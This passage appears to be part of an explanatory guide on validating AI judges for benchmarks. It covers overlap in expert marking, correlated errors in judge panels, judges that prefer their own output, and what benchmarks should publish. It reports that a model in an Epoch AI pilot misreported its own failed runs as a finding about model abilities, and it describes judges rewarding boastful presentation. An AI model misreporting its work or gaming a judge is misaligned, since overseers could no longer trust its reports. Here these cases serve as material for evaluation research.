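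Experts make mistakes too, so at least two should mark each text independently. An AI-written summary on the site SnipVote, *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), gives a rough idea of the risk when too few texts are marked twice. When pairs of human markers overlapped on only 5% of their labels, the validation picked the wrong judge as the best of ten 65% of the time. The summary suggests an overlap of about 25% for judges that are not borderline cases.

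The expert sample should contain impressive texts with serious faults and plain texts without them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a real example of the first kind. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its own staff's work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the response length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An expert who checked the set-up would notice the error, but a judge that read only the write-up might mistake it for an interesting result.

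RAND's judges were older models that did not reason before answering, so the figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current judges. Dev and colleagues urge developers to validate a judge against experts in the relevant field before using it.

### What can a panel of judges add?

The third part of Google's guidance is to use several judges, including at least two different models on the same text. Disagreement between them is a useful warning because at least one must be wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret.

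If three judges each make an error 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. If all three fall for the same texts, the vote is wrong in 10% of cases, exactly as often as a single judge. For averaged scores, the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.15 independent ones.

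*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This prevents three near-copies of one model from outvoting a judge that disagrees. But two judges may also agree because both are right, so it is better to measure how far their errors are correlated, which requires expert marks or solvers' results. Reweighting cannot help if every judge on the panel has the same weakness. For instance, the close agreement between o3 and GPT-4o on programming problems was not evidence that o3 was right.

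Judges from different developers are less likely to share a fault than versions of one model, but they were trained on much of the same text and may all associate confident wording with good work. The evaluator should therefore run the paired edit test on each judge and on the panel's combined score. If every judge adds 0.6 points for a boast, their average also rises by 0.6 points, so close agreement among the judges doesn't rule out a shared bias.

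### Does the judge prefer its own work?

Using judges from several developers also helps an evaluator detect whether a model favors its own writing. This matters when a model scores benchmark problems it wrote or answers from models in its own family.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* compares the scores a judge gives its own summaries with those it gives other models' summaries. If GPT-4 gives its own summary of an article a 3 and Claude 2's summary a 2, the result for Claude 2's is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. Equal scores would give 0.5. A result of 0.4 doesn't show bias by itself, because GPT-4's summary may have been better.

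Having two judges mark the same texts removes that difficulty. In another invented example, each model has written 100 answers to the same questions:

| Judge | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | Lead for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Model B | 6.6 | 6.9 | −0.3 |

Any real difference in quality is the same for both judges, so it can't explain why their verdicts differ by 0.8 points. At least one of them favours its own answers. The table doesn't show which one, and experts would have to mark the answers to find out.

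Human work of known quality can help show whether a judge rewards presentation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks against the standard for its employees. None met it, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. An evaluator could ask each model to compare its own attempt with an employee's work that meets the standard. If a model preferred its own attempt, better quality couldn't explain the preference.

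A more capable judge may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it.

The cause of self-preference is uncertain, and *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews several explanations. Judges may favour familiar text, or they may favour their own work because they recognise it. They may also give high scores to a certain style and write in that style themselves, in which case self-preference is another way of rewarding presentation. To test this, the evaluator can have a third model rewrite both sets of answers in one plain style, ask people to confirm that the content has not changed, and repeat the comparison. If the 0.8-point difference disappears, style was responsible. If it remains, the judge may favour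 the kinds of argument or example that its own model family tends to choose.

### When is a new test necessary?

A pass applies only to the judge, the rubric and the kind of text tested. If any of these changes, the evaluator needs to run a new test.

Liao and colleagues found that judges tend to apply a rule more leniently when it is part of a longer list, so adding a criterion to a rubric can change the verdicts on the others. Changing the wording around the rubric can also affect verdicts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to the prompt among the known faults of AI judges.

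A newer version of the judge model may respond differently to the same boast. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the evaluator should request a fixed version where possible. If no fixed version is available, having the judge score the same small set of pairs every week would reveal a change.

Training the model that writes the answers changes what the judge sees, even if the judge and the rubric stay the same. In the earlier medical experiments, a growing share of the new credit a weak judge gave was undeserved, so a test on the first answers would have missed much of the problem. The evaluator should therefore take recent high-scoring answers, make copies without the statements about the answer itself, and score both versions. The originals need new scores because some of them scored highly by luck.

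Each new test also needs some new wording. Christoph Heilig suspected that OpenAI had adjusted a model to recognise published nonsense phrases, and a judge could likewise learn to discount one familiar boast while still rewarding others. An evaluator can keep some old pairs to compare results over time and add new ones to check whether any improvement extends to wording that is new to the judge.

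### What should a benchmark publish?

Many benchmarks don't supply enough information for outsiders to check them. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that one benchmark had passed Epoch AI's latest reviews, three had flaws, and four others gave too little information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

To let others repeat a paired edit test, a benchmark's developers would need to publish:

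- the judge's exact version and settings, the date of the test, and the full instructions, rubric and scoring formula
- every version of every text, with the instructions that produced the edits
- the human verdicts on whether each pair kept its substance, including the pairs they dropped
- each individual score, so that others can calculate the spread and examine the top scores separately
- the expert marks, and the solvers and number of attempts behind each solve rate
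- the limit that they set for a tolerable effect before they saw the results.

Publishing the whole test makes it easier to train a model on it. A developer can instead release half of the pairs, with enough detail for others to write their own, and keep the rest private. Dev and colleagues at RAND faced a stricter limit because two of their collections contain sensitive biology. They released their code and the detailed error figures but kept those texts private. Other researchers can run the same method on their own material, but they can't check the biology marks.
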